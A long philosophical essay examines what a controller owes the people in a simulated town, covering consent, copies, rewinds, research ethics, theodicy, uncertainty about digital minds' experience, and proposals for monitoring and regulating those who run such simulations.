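Someone whose brain is to be copied can consent beforehand. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that we could ban attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. It is less clear how far that consent binds the emulation. Suppose a woman signs up for fifty years in a simulated town and wakes there remembering that she signed. Her agreement resembles an advance directive, which on Scholten and colleagues' model takes effect only when its author can no longer decide. She can still decide, so she may change her mind. If the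 emulation counts as a different person from the woman who signed, the agreement binds her even less.

Consent to being copied once doesn't cover being copied a thousand times. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if there is a market for compliance, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself to form "an enormous exploited underclass". If one applicant in ten thousand will work without wages or days off, a controller can reject the rest and fill the town with copies of that one. Every copy might sincerely consent, but their consent would be poor evidence that the terms were fair.

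### Approval that the controller has manufactured

A controller can manufacture approval by choosing people who will agree or, more crudely, by rewriting people's desires until they agree. Companies that make AI systems may face a similar temptation. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect economic pressure to train these systems to express a preference for servitude, or to deny being sentient whether or not they are.

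A good test of consent is whether the controller shaped the person to get that answer. If a random setting made a man cheerful at birth, his consent forty years later can still count, but not if the controller made him cheerful the week before she asked. A rule that ignored all consent the controller had influenced would leave none, because she or an earlier controller set everyone's temperament. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities uses a similar idea for disabled people and their supporters, and treats fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence. It adds that protection against such influence must respect people's right to take risks and make mistakes.

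A controller can also get a yes without altering anyone's desires. Suppose she asks a woman for consent, hears no, rewinds the simulation by an hour and asks again in slightly different words. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, she has an 89% chance of at least one yes in ten attempts. The woman remembers only the conversation in which she agreed. To rule this out, the first answer has to stand, and a record of it has to survive any rewind.

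### Asking a copy

If the controller wants to spare the town the shock of meeting her, she might copy one woman, explain everything to the copy and ask what the copy thinks. The copy's answer should predict the woman's better than any relative could, since the copy starts with the same memories and values. The controller could even raise the copy's mood for a month and see how the copy responds.

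But the copy is a person who would have to live through any failure, and nobody asked her whether she wanted to take part. Even if the trial goes well, she still has a husband and children who think she never left home, and the controller has to find somewhere for her to live. Deleting her would end a life that may by then be a month longer than the original's. Returning her to the town would mean either putting her in the same house as the original or erasing her memory of what she had learned.

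If a controller copies someone and asks the copy whether she agrees to a change, her answer isn't the original's consent. Once the two have separated, the copy might agree to a change that only the original will have to live with. A twin can be a very good guide to what her sister would say, but her sister still has to sign the form. A copy's answer can therefore be evidence for a substituted judgment, but getting it places a burden on the copy. That burden would be hard to justify for a change that only improves people's moods if the controller could ask them directly.

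### Telling people that they are simulated

Talking to the inhabitants means telling them that they live in a simulation. Some would take the news calmly, as people who already believe in a creator do. Others might stop trusting their memories, or wonder whether their neighbours really feel anything. The town would change too. A farmer who knows that the controller can set the rainfall may spend his evenings petitioning her instead of digging a ditch, and the council may devote itself to pleasing her.

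The controller can't easily take the news back, because erasing it from a thousand memories would be a far bigger interference than the one she was asking about. She also can't ask people whether they would rather not know, since the question gives most of it away. She could look for views that people already hold, because many of them will have wondered whether they would want to know an unwelcome truth. But if she finds 700 who would want to know and 300 who wouldn't, she still can't satisfy both groups, because the people she tells will talk to the others.

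A controller who offers to change the moods of people in a simulated town perhaps needn't tell them everything. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing any chemistry, as long as he knows what it will do to him, what the risks are and whether it wears off. By that standard, the townspeople need to know that someone outside the town can change their moods directly and is offering to do so. They might not need to know that they run on a computer. But they would be bound to ask who she is and what else she can do, and if she lied, their consent would rest on deception. Any honest offer probably ends in full disclosure, so she should be ready for that before she makes one.

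Letting people know whose power they live under also seems worth some disruption. Someone who found out that a stranger had been reading her mind for forty years would be upset, but few would conclude that the stranger should have hidden it for another forty. The case for silence is strongest when the controller plans no further changes and people could do nothing with the knowledge except worry.

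### A procedure for offering better moods

Suppose the controller has cured the 49 and now wants to offer the third change, which raises moods by 2. She could proceed as follows.

1. **Disclosure.** She tells the whole town who she is, what she can do and what she proposes, and then answers questions for a year before anyone has to decide.
2. **Individual choice.** Each adult says yes or no, with help from friends if they like, and anyone who says nothing keeps their present mood. No majority can decide for the rest. She checks that those who say yes understand the offer, using something like the test Scholten and colleagues describe.
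3. **A trial.** Those who agree live at the higher mood for a month. Their moods then return to normal automatically, and they wait a week before deciding whether to make the change last.
4. **Reversal.** Anyone can undo the change at any time, without giving a reason. Once a year everyone goes back to their old mood for a week and decides again.
5. **A way out.** Anyone who no longer wants to live under her control can leave.

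The automatic return in the third step matters because the change may affect the judgment of the person who has to assess it. A man who feels wonderful may approve of almost anything, including the change that made him feel that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict in dementia. A woman who prizes her intellect writes that nobody should prolong her life if she loses it. Later, with dementia, she enjoys gardening and music and no longer cares about what she wrote. Philosophers disagree about whether her earlier wishes or her present ones should prevail. The townspeople can avoid most of this problem because, unlike a person with dementia, they can return to their earlier state for a week and think it over.

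Someone in the trial might demand on the last day that the controller leave his mood where it is. He would be asking her to break an arrangement he made earlier, much as Daniel did. The Committee itself says that people should decide for themselves when an advance directive takes effect, without a test of their abilities. This man agreed to a fixed date and loses only a week of good spirits, so the controller has a decent case for holding him to it.

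MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that sentient digital minds should at least be able to express their interests freely and accurately, be able to refuse requested tasks for good reasons, and have some capacity to express a desire to leave their current circumstances. They also suggest that we might consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Without the ban, a controller could let someone leave and then restart them from an earlier backup.

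These brief suggestions, from a long paper about preparing for advanced AI, are sensible as minimum standards, but they are too weak for the town in two ways. First, a man shouldn't need a good reason to refuse to have his mood changed, since it is his mood. The Committee sets no such condition when it says that a disabled person must be able to refuse or end support at any time. Second, being able to *express* a wish to leave does little good if the controller may ignore it.

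She would also need to offer people somewhere to go, such as a second town with a different controller or a robot body in her own world. If she can only offer to pause them for good or switch them off, few will accept, and she can't treat their staying as consent. David Hume made the same point in 1748 about people who supposedly agree to be governed because they don't emigrate. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

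### Where the procedure fails

The procedure doesn't make the two sides equal, even when the townsman has a second town to move to. The Committee objects to institutions whose directors hold their residents' legal capacity, because this gives the institution all power over them. Its remedy is to let residents choose where and with whom to live. A resident who moves out no longer depends on the director, but a townsman who moves still depends on whoever controls the new town. If he stays, he can refuse the moods his controller offers, but he still needs her electricity to run. She also runs every step of the procedure, and nobody inside can check whether she has rewound the simulation to undo a refusal, so somebody outside has to enforce the safeguards.

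Each person's choice also affects their neighbours. If 700 people accept, the 300 who decline will live in a much more cheerful town, where a widow still grieving after two years may hear that she has only herself to blame. Employers may prefer cheerful workers. The controller could forbid employers to ask about moods, but cheerfulness is hard to hide.

Low mood can distort the decision too. A man who feels hopeless may refuse because he is sure nothing will help, yet he could still pass any test of understanding. The controller may encourage him to try the month, or ask his friends to talk to him. If she raises his mood so that he can decide better, she has made the decision for him.

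Restoring a person's earlier mood does not undo everything the changed mood affected. The unhappily married woman might stay with her husband through a cheerful year, have a child and then go back to her earlier mood of 3. The controller could undo that year by rewinding the whole town, but the other 999 residents would lose a year of their lives as well.

Children can't consent, and every child born in the town needs some starting mood. The best interests standard is the only one of the three that applies to a newborn, and it gives the controller a reason to choose 5 over 3 if she thinks good moods are good for people. Within a couple of generations, the adults' refusals might make no difference to the mood of the town. She could let parents choose the mood instead, as they choose a school, but choosing a school doesn't let them set a child's temperament.

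The procedure also takes years, whereas the change itself takes a keystroke. Even if a controller accepts only a duty to help when helping is easy, the delay is a weak excuse for not offering better moods, because most of it takes her very little effort. But asking does change what she can owe. She can't owe the 950 a higher mood that some of them would turn down, so at most she owes each of them a genuine offer.

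## Whether a simulation's purpose can justify leaving its people unhappy

The controller may say that she can't make even that offer, because it would defeat her purpose in running the town. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons why an advanced civilisation might simulate people in detail, including scientific research, rerunning history, bringing back the dead and entertainment. Few people would accept entertainment as an excuse for leaving somebody in chronic pain, but the other purposes need a fuller answer, as do the claims that hardship improves people's characters and that helping them takes too many resources.

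### Research on people who never agreed to it

In *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, Merali reports Sandberg's example of a society choosing between two ways to spend its health budget. One makes people healthier overall but leaves a minority suffering horribly. The other gives everyone the same care, which may be poor. Simulating both policies might help the society decide.

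Suppose the town is a simulation of the unequal policy and the 50 are the people it leaves untreated. If the controller cures them, she won't learn what the policy does to people like them. A country of 60 million might then adopt the policy without knowing its effects and leave 3 million people in pain. That is a serious reason not to press the key, and a total utilitarian might find it decisive.

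Medical researchers face the same temptation. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known international code for research on human beings, allows a study only if its importance outweighs the risks and burdens to the participants. The 3 million could meet that condition. But under the code, the pursuit of knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), the drafters of the latest version considered adding "social value" to the purposes of research. They dropped the phrase after the public found it vague, but kept the rule about precedence.

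That rule doesn't have to forbid nearly all research, as it might seem to if taken literally. A healthy volunteer who gives blood for a study gets a sore arm for somebody else's benefit, but he agreed to it and can withdraw whenever he likes. The townspeople have agreed to nothing, and the code doesn't let researchers enrol competent adults who haven't freely consented. It allows some research on people who can't consent, but only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden, and years of chronic pain are more than a minimal burden.

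The controller could reply that asking people would spoil her results, because they behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Psychologists have the same problem, and the American Psychological Association's ethics code lets them deceive participants if a valuable study can't work otherwise, but not about research likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. A controller who secretly studied how the townspeople vote might stay within that limit, but one who kept the 50 in pain would not.

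She might also compare the 50 to patients taking a placebo, whom researchers leave untreated to see whether a drug works. The World Medical Association accepts placebos when no proven treatment exists, or when sound method requires them and going without treatment won't expose participants to extra risk of serious or irreversible harm. Neither condition is met here, because the controller has a proven treatment and severe pain that lasts for years is a serious harm. Even when a placebo is acceptable, researchers must consider stopping the trial once the results are conclusive, and they must arrange beforehand for participants to keep receiving a treatment that helped them and that they still need.

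A controller could often learn what she wants to know in another way. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests that simulated tests could be more ethical than ordinary ones because they might reduce participants' suffering or allow them to consent. She could use emulations of people who volunteered, or figures that feel nothing, if such figures behaved realistically enough.

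The 950 are different, because medical researchers don't have to make healthy volunteers happier. If the controller owes the 950 nothing more than a life at 3, she doesn't need research to justify leaving them there. If she does owe them an offer of better moods, a useful study might justify making them wait a year for it, since nobody would suffer in the meantime. It would be much harder to justify making them wait for the rest of their lives.

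### Sandberg's proposals for emulations

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. As BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* explains, under this principle researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then need as much justification as pinching a real mouse's tail. Experimenting on emulations would spare real mice, but it wouldn't reduce suffering unless the emulations suffered less.

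Emulated animals might well suffer less if, as Sandberg suggests in the Live Science article, researchers gave them virtual painkillers or left out their pain systems altogether. Someone studying how a mouse remembers a maze has no obvious need for it to feel pain, although someone studying pain does. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, also lists among his questions how researchers could guarantee emulations a good quality of life, which involves more than sparing them pain.

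Sandberg thinks a duty of care can outlast the purpose of an experiment. Early scans might produce brain-damaged human emulations. If it would be wrong to let a biological patient in the same condition die, it would also be wrong to switch off the emulation. He foresees many of these "patients", who would use significant resources, contribute nothing to the research and have no realistic chance of a cure. If he is right, the controller can't stop caring for the townspeople just because her study is over.

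A human emulation might volunteer for a very painful experiment on the understanding that researchers would delete the copy that suffered and restore a backup. Sandberg leaves open whether this would be moral. He says current views on self-experimentation rule it out, but that ideas about acceptable suffering have changed before.

The arrangement is harder to defend if the volunteer changes her mind. Suppose she agrees at nine o'clock and by noon is begging the researchers to stop. Under the Helsinki code they would have to let her withdraw. If they carry on and then restore the nine o'clock backup, she may cheerfully volunteer again the next day. Her willingness is poor evidence that the experiment is acceptable, because she remembers nothing of it.

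### Compensating people afterwards

Merali asked Sandberg what to do if the people in the health-care simulation turned out to be conscious. Sandberg mentioned the suggestion of moving them after the run to another simulation where they could lead pleasant lives. When Merali said that this sounded like sending people to heaven, Sandberg conceded that it was "a stolen idea".

Deciding which version of a person to move is hard. If someone has died with Alzheimer's disease, it seems unfair to send her to paradise without her memories, so the controller might restore a younger version. But should that be the woman before or after she fell in love, had a child or changed her religion? Sandberg says perhaps the controller should bring back copies of her from every point in her life. Even one copy for each day of a seventy-year life would come to more than 25,000 people, and thousands of them would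 expect to live with the same husband.

Suppose a townswoman was healthy until she was 40 and then spent 30 years in pain. If the controller restores her as she was at 39, the pleasant life goes to someone who doesn't remember any pain, while the woman who went through it gets nothing. It would be better to restore her as she was at 70, but without the pain. If illness has also damaged someone's mind, the controller could try to repair it while keeping as many memories as possible.

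Choosing the right version doesn't make it acceptable to cause the harm. The World Medical Association requires compensation and treatment for people harmed by research, but it also requires researchers to follow all its other rules. A man who breaks your leg on purpose owes you money, but paying you doesn't make what he did acceptable. Compensation is more suitable for a controller like the technician who restored a backup without knowing there were people in it.

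### Faithful history

A historian may have to leave suffering in her simulation because it is part of what she is studying. If she recreates an English village in 1349 to learn how people coped with the plague, she can't cure the plague without ruining the study. Lyons thought a society committed to ending suffering wouldn't run such a simulation at all.

Turchin and colleagues suggest that even a benevolent AI might run a simulation containing suffering, by turning off people's experience whenever their pain passed a certain threshold. Those people would go on behaving as before but feel nothing, and afterwards they might have bleak, false memories of having suffered.

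A historian may not be able to remove the suffering from a simulation while keeping it accurate. Chalmers thinks that a perfect simulation of a brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original. If so, the historian would have to change how the simulated brain worked to turn off its experience, and its behaviour might change too. She could substitute a cruder program that imitated someone in agony, but she would lose some accuracy.

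Even if the method worked, the false memories could cause suffering. A man who seems to remember a week of agony may suffer nightmares about it for years. The method is also badly suited to chronic pain. If a woman's pain were above the threshold all day, she would hardly ever be conscious, so she would lose her friends' company along with the pain. Ending the pain is better for the 50, unless someone needs them to go on acting as if they were in pain.

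None of us could tell from memory whether a simulator had blocked our pain above some threshold and left us with memories of feeling it, because the memories would be much the same either way. But someone with a raging toothache can at least be sure that any such threshold is higher than the pain she is feeling now.

One historical purpose might benefit the simulated people themselves. Turchin and colleagues imagine a future AI that uses the records left by the dead to rerun their whole world and so reconstruct them. Each person would relive her life up to her death and then wake up somewhere better. Some people would probably accept suffering through plague a second time in return for this, though nobody could ask them first.

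The AI would have a good reason for the rerun only if it had no gentler way to recover who the people were. Schwitzgebel points out that a simulation could begin today with everyone's memories already in place. If the AI knew enough to write accurate memories, it could let people remember the plague without making them catch it again.

### What helping would cost

Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating one human mind takes roughly 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ calculations per second, so the town would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²³, which could be expensive. But raising someone's mood mostly changes what the machine calculates rather than how much, so running people at a mood of 5 should cost about the same as running them at 3. Cost is a better excuse for refusing things that need more computing, such as extra land or much longer lives.

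The controller might still lose her funding by helping. Suppose the organisation that pays for the electricity wants data on untreated pain and will stop paying if she cures the 50. She then has a real excuse for not curing them today, because all 1,000 people could die without power. She should save the state of the town and look for someone else to pay. If she started the town on those terms, she would also have to explain why.

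Another controller might say that she can't help because she never built any controls. Schwitzgebel imagines a god who launches a world and then watches its atrocities in horror, unable to intervene. He calls this a terrible design mistake and says that a world full of conscious, suffering people needs "a good user interface". Even if the controller can't help now, she shouldn't have launched the world without controls, just as a ferry company shouldn't let a ship sail without lifeboats.

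### Hardship and character

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the British philosopher John Hick gave the best-known argument that hardship improves people. He was defending God against the problem of evil, the difficulty of explaining why an all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow so much suffering. Hick thought God wanted a world of "soul-making", in which immature people gradually become good through their own choices. He thought critics were wrong to expect God to have built a comfortable paradise, as someone might build a cage for a pet.

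Hick held that good character is worth more when someone develops it by facing difficulty and temptation than when she has it from the start. He asked his readers to imagine a world in which nobody could get hurt, where bullets did no damage and careless drivers never injured anyone. Nobody there would need courage, and there would be few chances to be kind because nobody would need help.

This is a good argument against removing every difficulty from the town, but a weak one for leaving the 50 in pain. Pain makes some people braver, but it leaves others bitter or too tired to care about anyone else. Hick admitted that a great deal of suffering seems to crush people, but argued that if suffering always did visible good, people would have no reason to pity or help those who suffer. He also believed that soul-making continues after death.

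The controller can't rely on an afterlife unless she provides one. Hick's point about pity implies that the pain of the 50 is useful partly because it gives their neighbours a chance to be kind. But the neighbours would have plenty of other chances if the pain stopped, since people would still lose their parents and quarrel with their husbands.

The controller can also check whether the pain is doing any good by reading the minds of the 50, so she can't claim, as a believer can, that suffering improves people in ways we don't notice. If she finds after five years that a man has become no wiser or kinder, she can't keep him in pain for the sake of his character. The argument that suffering builds character doesn't support keeping the 950 at 3 either, because cheerful people still face temptation and have to make sacrifices.

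### Using simulators to defend God

Some philosophers have used the idea of a controller to explain why a good God would allow disease and earthquakes. A common defence of God is that people's freedom is valuable enough to justify letting them do wrong. This applies more easily to murder than to cancer, which nobody seems to have chosen. Dainton (2018), in *Natural Evil*, argues that suffering like that caused by cancer seems such a serious problem for believers only because our technology is primitive. More advanced civilisations will be able to create artificial worlds, and ours could be one of them. Crummett explains that cancer would then be a wrong done by our simulation's makers, so the defence based on freedom would cover it. He compares this with theories that blame apparently natural evils on the biblical Fall.

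Dainton's argument may help defend God, but it doesn't help defend the controller, because it treats disease in a simulation as the result of the makers' wrongdoing. If research or soul-making justified what the makers did, they would have done nothing wrong, and their freedom to do wrong couldn't explain the disease. The argument also assumes that God values the makers' freedom enough to let them harm billions of people, though believers have to say something similar about dictators.

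In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2011), David Kyle Johnson responds to believers who say they know God exists and so don't need to explain natural evil. He argues that they should then conclude that God didn't design our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation. He expects them to find this very hard to accept.

Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, asks instead how good simulators could have made a world as painful as ours. He assumes that a civilisation advanced enough to simulate people would be morally advanced too, and he finds three possible explanations:

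1. Ours is the first simulation to contain beings who matter morally, so its makers didn't know what would happen.
2. The makers expect to learn something that will do enough good to outweigh the suffering.
3. They forgot about the simulation and left it running.

The town's controller knows about the pain and hasn't forgotten the town, so only the second explanation could help her. Gualeni mainly intends it for makers who lack full control. He thinks makers with complete knowledge and control would have nothing to learn from a simulation, because everything they could find out from it would already be in its design. But control doesn't guarantee knowledge, since programmers can change any line of a program and still have to run it to see what it does. A powerful controller could therefore have a real research question, though she would still face the objections to using people without their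 consent.

Gualeni also suggests that makers with full control could go back after getting their answer and edit out the suffering, so that as far as the simulated people were concerned it never happened. This seems wrong if they were conscious the first time. If a surgeon operates without an anaesthetic and then gives the patient a drug that erases his memory of it, the patient was still in agony during the operation. Rewinding the simulation would likewise remove the memories and later effects of the pain, but the simulated people would already have felt it.

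### Whether God's excuses work for a controller

Believers and non-believers can both check whether their views about God fit their views about human creators. Someone may hold that people who create conscious minds owe those minds wellbeing simply because they created them. If God created us, she must then either explain why God doesn't owe us wellbeing too or accept that God does, which makes the amount of suffering in the world harder to explain. Someone who thinks God owes us nothing as our creator has to explain why human creators would owe anything to the minds they make.

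The same test applies to what creatures owe their creator. Most people would find it odd if a simulated farmer had to worship the programmer who made him. If he doesn't have to, that is some evidence that any duty we have to worship God comes from something other than God's having created us.

People can pass the test by finding a relevant difference between God and a human creator. Murphy points to God's perfection, which no human controller shares. The test also covers only duties that come from creating someone. The woman who inherited the town created nobody, but the 50 people in pain depend on her and she can easily cure them. A believer could therefore deny that creators owe their creatures anything and still think she ought to do so.

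| Defence of God | What God would have | What the controller has |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | A reason to let people make their own choices | The same reason, but nobody chose the chronic pain |
| Soul-making | Unlimited time to complete it after death | Only as much time as she can keep the machine running |
| Best possible world | No better world to create | At least one clear improvement, ending the pain |
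| Unknown greater goods | Knowledge of goods that we can't see | No knowledge of any good that the pain serves |

The appeal to unknown goods is the most interesting of these, because it can seem to excuse almost anything. A beginner who can't see the point of a grandmaster's chess move shouldn't assume it was a blunder. Similarly, some philosophers say that our failure to see why God allows a child's illness is only weak evidence that God has no good reason.

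The townspeople might reasonably give a much wiser controller the same benefit of the doubt. But that doesn't help the controller decide what to do, because she is the one choosing the move. If she has a good reason for leaving the 50 in pain, she should know what it is. She can't justify her choice by saying there might be a reason she has never thought of.

The possibility that curing the 50 might have some terrible effect she can't foresee doesn't excuse her from doing it. Leaving them in pain might have such an effect too, and the pain is already terrible. The same excuse would also cover the passer-by who leaves the child in the pond. But if she had a specific warning, such as a trusted colleague telling her that the cure had crashed another town, she should find out why before using it.

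### If we are the ones inside

Schwitzgebel thinks we should hope we aren't simulated. He puts the probability that we are at only about 0.1% to 1%, whereas Chalmers puts it at roughly 25% or more. One of Schwitzgebel's worries is that our simulation could be small or brief. It might contain a single city, or it might have started five minutes ago and be due for deletion in another five. We couldn't count on a tomorrow, because our existence would depend on the plans of beings we know nothing about.

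Schwitzgebel also worries about how those beings treat us. He says that our creators would owe us benevolence because they would be responsible for our existence and for how happy or miserable we are. They could presumably have prevented enormous suffering by giving Hitler a heart attack, which nobody would have recognised as a miracle. Schwitzgebel admits that this might have led to something even worse, but he thinks nobody would conclude that from looking at the world unless they already believed in a good creator.

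The heart attack also shows that the controller can sometimes help without anyone noticing. She could let the 50 recover gradually over a few months, and their doctors would think the illness had run its course. If she objects that her research depends on the townspeople not knowing about her, that is a reason to help them discreetly.

Chalmers thinks life in a large, stable simulation could have most of what makes life good, including real friendships and achievements. Schwitzgebel could accept this and still find something worse about it. He compares a child who dies through murder or neglect with one who dies in an unforeseeable accident. The children lose the same thing, but someone has also wronged the first child.

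Gualeni takes some comfort in thinking that our suffering probably isn't futile unless our simulators are evil or deranged. One of the 50 might feel slightly better if she learned that her pain had helped improve a health service in the controller's world. She might also ask why nobody had told her about the study, and whether the controller already had enough data to end it.

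## Acting under doubt about what simulated people feel, and who checks the controller

A controller with no good reason for leaving the 50 in pain may use doubt about whether they feel any as an excuse. She can read every belief in the town, including a man's belief that his back hurts, but that doesn't tell her whether he feels pain. Godfrey-Smith puts the chance of human-like experience in a simulation at 10%. If she is as sceptical as he is, does she owe the 50 any less?

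When she can help without giving anything up, her doubt makes almost no difference. Ending the pain gains 300 points if the townspeople feel and nothing if they don't, so if there is a 10% chance that they feel, pressing the key is worth 30 points on average. The same 10% applies to harvests and moods, so her doubt doesn't change which of them does the most good. Similarly, a driver who can easily steer round a heap of leaves should do so even if there is only a one in ten chance that a child is hiding inside.

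Doubt about whether simulated people feel matters more when helping them uses resources that others need. Suppose the electricity that runs the town could instead keep a hospital ward of 20 patients open. Nobody doubts that the patients feel, which strengthens their claim. But if we multiply by the probability of feeling, a thousand people with a 10% chance of feeling count as much as a hundred who certainly do, so the patients don't automatically take priority.

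The controller may also be unsure what the townspeople feel. If she is 90% sure that the key relieves pain and thinks there is a 10% chance that it causes the same amount, pressing it still gains 240 points on average. If the simulated minds were quite unlike ours, her confidence might fall to 50%, and she would have no idea whether she was helping. That ignorance could excuse her for not pressing the key, but it wouldn't excuse her for having started a machine full of minds that she couldn't interpret.

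### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Saad and Bradley, the philosophers who imagined Emma, have a proposal for avoiding this position, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent. It has three steps:

1. Developers create an advanced digital system only if they can tell from the way it works what its experiences would be like.
2. They monitor its internal states while it runs.
3. They prevent it from entering states that go with suffering in humans.

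The first step is the difficult one. A system passes if the laws of nature would allow someone to turn a normally functioning human brain into it gradually, replacing no more than a tenth of the brain at a time and keeping its functional organisation the same throughout. Functional organisation here means how the parts affect one another, in enough detail to determine what the person can do.

Saad and Bradley then use Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument to connect how a system works with how it feels. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of an apple or the hurt of a burn. Applied to pain, the argument runs like this:

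1. Suppose a woman is comfortable, but the silicon brain at the end of the series would be in agony, although it works in just the same way as hers.
2. Then somewhere in the series there are two neighbouring brains that feel very different.
3. A surgeon could fit a switch that swaps the parts in which those two differ, so that one person swung back and forth between comfort and agony.
4. Both sets of parts do the same job, so she would go on saying that she was comfortable and would notice nothing.
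5. It is hard to believe that a rational person with a normally functioning mind could miss a change like that.
6. So the silicon brain, if it is conscious, probably feels much as the woman did.

The brain can be replaced a tenth at a time, in ten steps, so at least one step must account for a tenth or more of any total difference in feeling. If the total difference is between comfort and agony, a tenth of it ought to be noticeable. This is a reply to the objection, against the second step, that a big difference could build up through changes too small to notice.

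The fifth step is more open to doubt, because some stroke patients don't notice that they have lost half their field of vision. A defender can fairly reply that a stroke damages the brain, whereas this woman's brain works perfectly at every stage. But nobody has had part of their brain switched back and forth, so our sense of what she would notice is untested.

The last step covers only what the 50 would feel if they were conscious, so a sceptic can accept the argument and still deny that they are. Godfrey-Smith would probably object to an earlier step, because he thinks replacement parts would change the brain's timing and so the way it works. If he is right, emulations on ordinary computers fail the test, and under the proposal nobody may create them.

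Whole brain emulation is the method most likely to pass, because it copies the organisation of a human brain. An emulated toothache should therefore produce the same pattern of activity as a toothache in a human brain. There is no particular reason to expect systems that programmers write by hand, or that learn from large amounts of data, to be organised like us. Saad and Bradley conclude that we have a moral reason to prefer emulation to other ways of making digital minds.

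One drawback of the restriction is that it rules out every advanced system with an unfamiliar design, including any that might be less prone to suffering than we are. It is also hard to check that a system passes. Engineers would have to work this out from theory, because building the intermediate brains would create minds they haven't yet cleared. And the monitoring can detect only the kinds of suffering that humans have. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Emma's training takes her into states well outside the normal human range, where human brain science might not show whether she is suffering.

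### What counts as prevention

Under the proposal, the controller could protect the townspeople from things that hurt, or change how they process those things. She couldn't delete whatever part of the program produces pain, because the result would no longer match a normally functioning human. Deleting it might not be kind anyway, since people born unable to feel bodily pain tend to be injured often and die young.

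Saad and Bradley consider ways of relaxing their rules that resemble the last two changes in the town. One is to shift a mind's whole emotional scale upwards, so that every event feels better than it would to a human but events keep the same ranking and the same distances between them. Raising everybody's mood by 2 would do this. Another is to alter a mind's thoughts so that it accepts its pain as a means to its ends, as a marathon runner does. The pain may then no longer count as suffering. The man who keeps his pain as a penance came to that view himself, but a controller who put the same thought into the other 49 people would be brainwashing them.

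Saad and Bradley take the worry about brainwashing seriously, but reply that anyone who makes a digital mind shapes its thinking from the start. That reply doesn't help a controller whose people already exist. They leave autonomy for later work, so their proposal is more useful for detecting suffering than for deciding which remedies a controller may use.

The proposal covers only suffering that is bad on the whole, since it would be absurd to prevent every unpleasant feeling. A controller could then let a widow grieve, though somebody has to decide whose grief is bad on the whole. The proposal requires nothing for the 950 people living at 3, since they may not be suffering at all.

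### Avoiding the doubtful cases

Schwitzgebel and Garza would avoid this doubt by having designers make only systems that clearly deserve the consideration we give one another or clearly don't. When a being's moral status is unclear, we may sacrifice real people's interests for an object that feels nothing, or enslave or kill a person we mistook for an object.

This is good advice for someone about to start a town, but for now it would stop nearly everyone from starting one. No simulated person has a clear status as long as philosophers disagree as widely as Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith do. The advice also doesn't help once the town is running. A controller who switched it off because she was unsure of the inhabitants' status might be killing a thousand people.

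The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* rejects this, mainly because the same research could help developers to avoid creating conscious systems or to treat them better. Developers might also create one by accident. A design called Perceiver turned out to contain some elements of a "global workspace", which one leading theory associates with consciousness, although its designers hadn't intended this. Butlin and Lappas propose five principles instead:

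1. Research should aim mainly to prevent the mistreatment of conscious systems and to understand the risks and benefits of making them.
2. Organisations should develop such systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims and they take effective steps to minimise suffering.
3. They should proceed gradually and consult outside experts on whether to continue.
4. They should share what they learn, except for details that would help irresponsible people to build conscious systems.
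5. They shouldn't claim to know more about AI consciousness than they do.

The second principle would rule out starting the town for entertainment, and probably for studying health policy too. Butlin and Lappas are writing about the present phase of AI development, and allow that other purposes might become acceptable later. They say an organisation that comes to believe it has accidentally made a conscious system should generally pause its work and not deploy the system. The technician who restored a backup of the town could follow this advice fairly easily, because the people inside would not notice a pause, though he would still have to restart them eventually.

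### Two genies

All of this advice is for the people who hold the power, and they are badly placed to judge themselves because admitting to suffering in their machines can be against their interests. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's makers have an incentive to keep her from appearing to suffer, which is easier than preventing the suffering. The town's controller could likewise stop the 50 from complaining and then report that complaints had fallen to zero.

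Butlin and Lappas suggest public commitments, directors whose job is to hold the organisation to those commitments, and independent auditors. An auditor who works for several competing companies can risk displeasing one of them. But they admit that such measures may fail when the incentive to behave badly is strong, and think laws will probably be necessary.

Chomanski starts from the same problem but trusts lawmakers less. He imagines an implant with a remote control that can alter a person's moods, intelligence and personality or kill her instantly. If a man called Balthasar agrees, a genie will turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry the implant for life, and only Balthasar will hold the remote control.

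In the first version, everyone in Balthasar's world reliably does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it. In the second, people care only about themselves and often enjoy hurting others, so it would be wrong to make the offer or to accept it. The child is equally vulnerable in both versions, but in the second, other people are more likely to use their power over her to harm her.

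Someone who objects to domination will object even to the first version, but Chomanski's verdict on it is still plausible, because refusing would leave the embryo with no life. He is mainly concerned, though, with a world like ours, where most people are neither saints nor sadists. Balthasar might neglect the child when her interests conflicted with his, or he might mean well but not know how to help. So Chomanski wants institutions that give him an incentive to protect her.

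### Licences, inspectors and review boards

Whoever staffs those institutions will have the same failings as Balthasar. Chomanski uses this point against the obvious ways of regulating controllers:

| Safeguard | His model for it | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for controllers | Proposals to license parents | Interest groups could capture the body that grants them |
| Inspection and punishment | Child protection services | Several studies found that investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing |
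| Review of research | The boards that approve studies on humans | Critics say they work badly, and nobody has a good way to measure how well they work |
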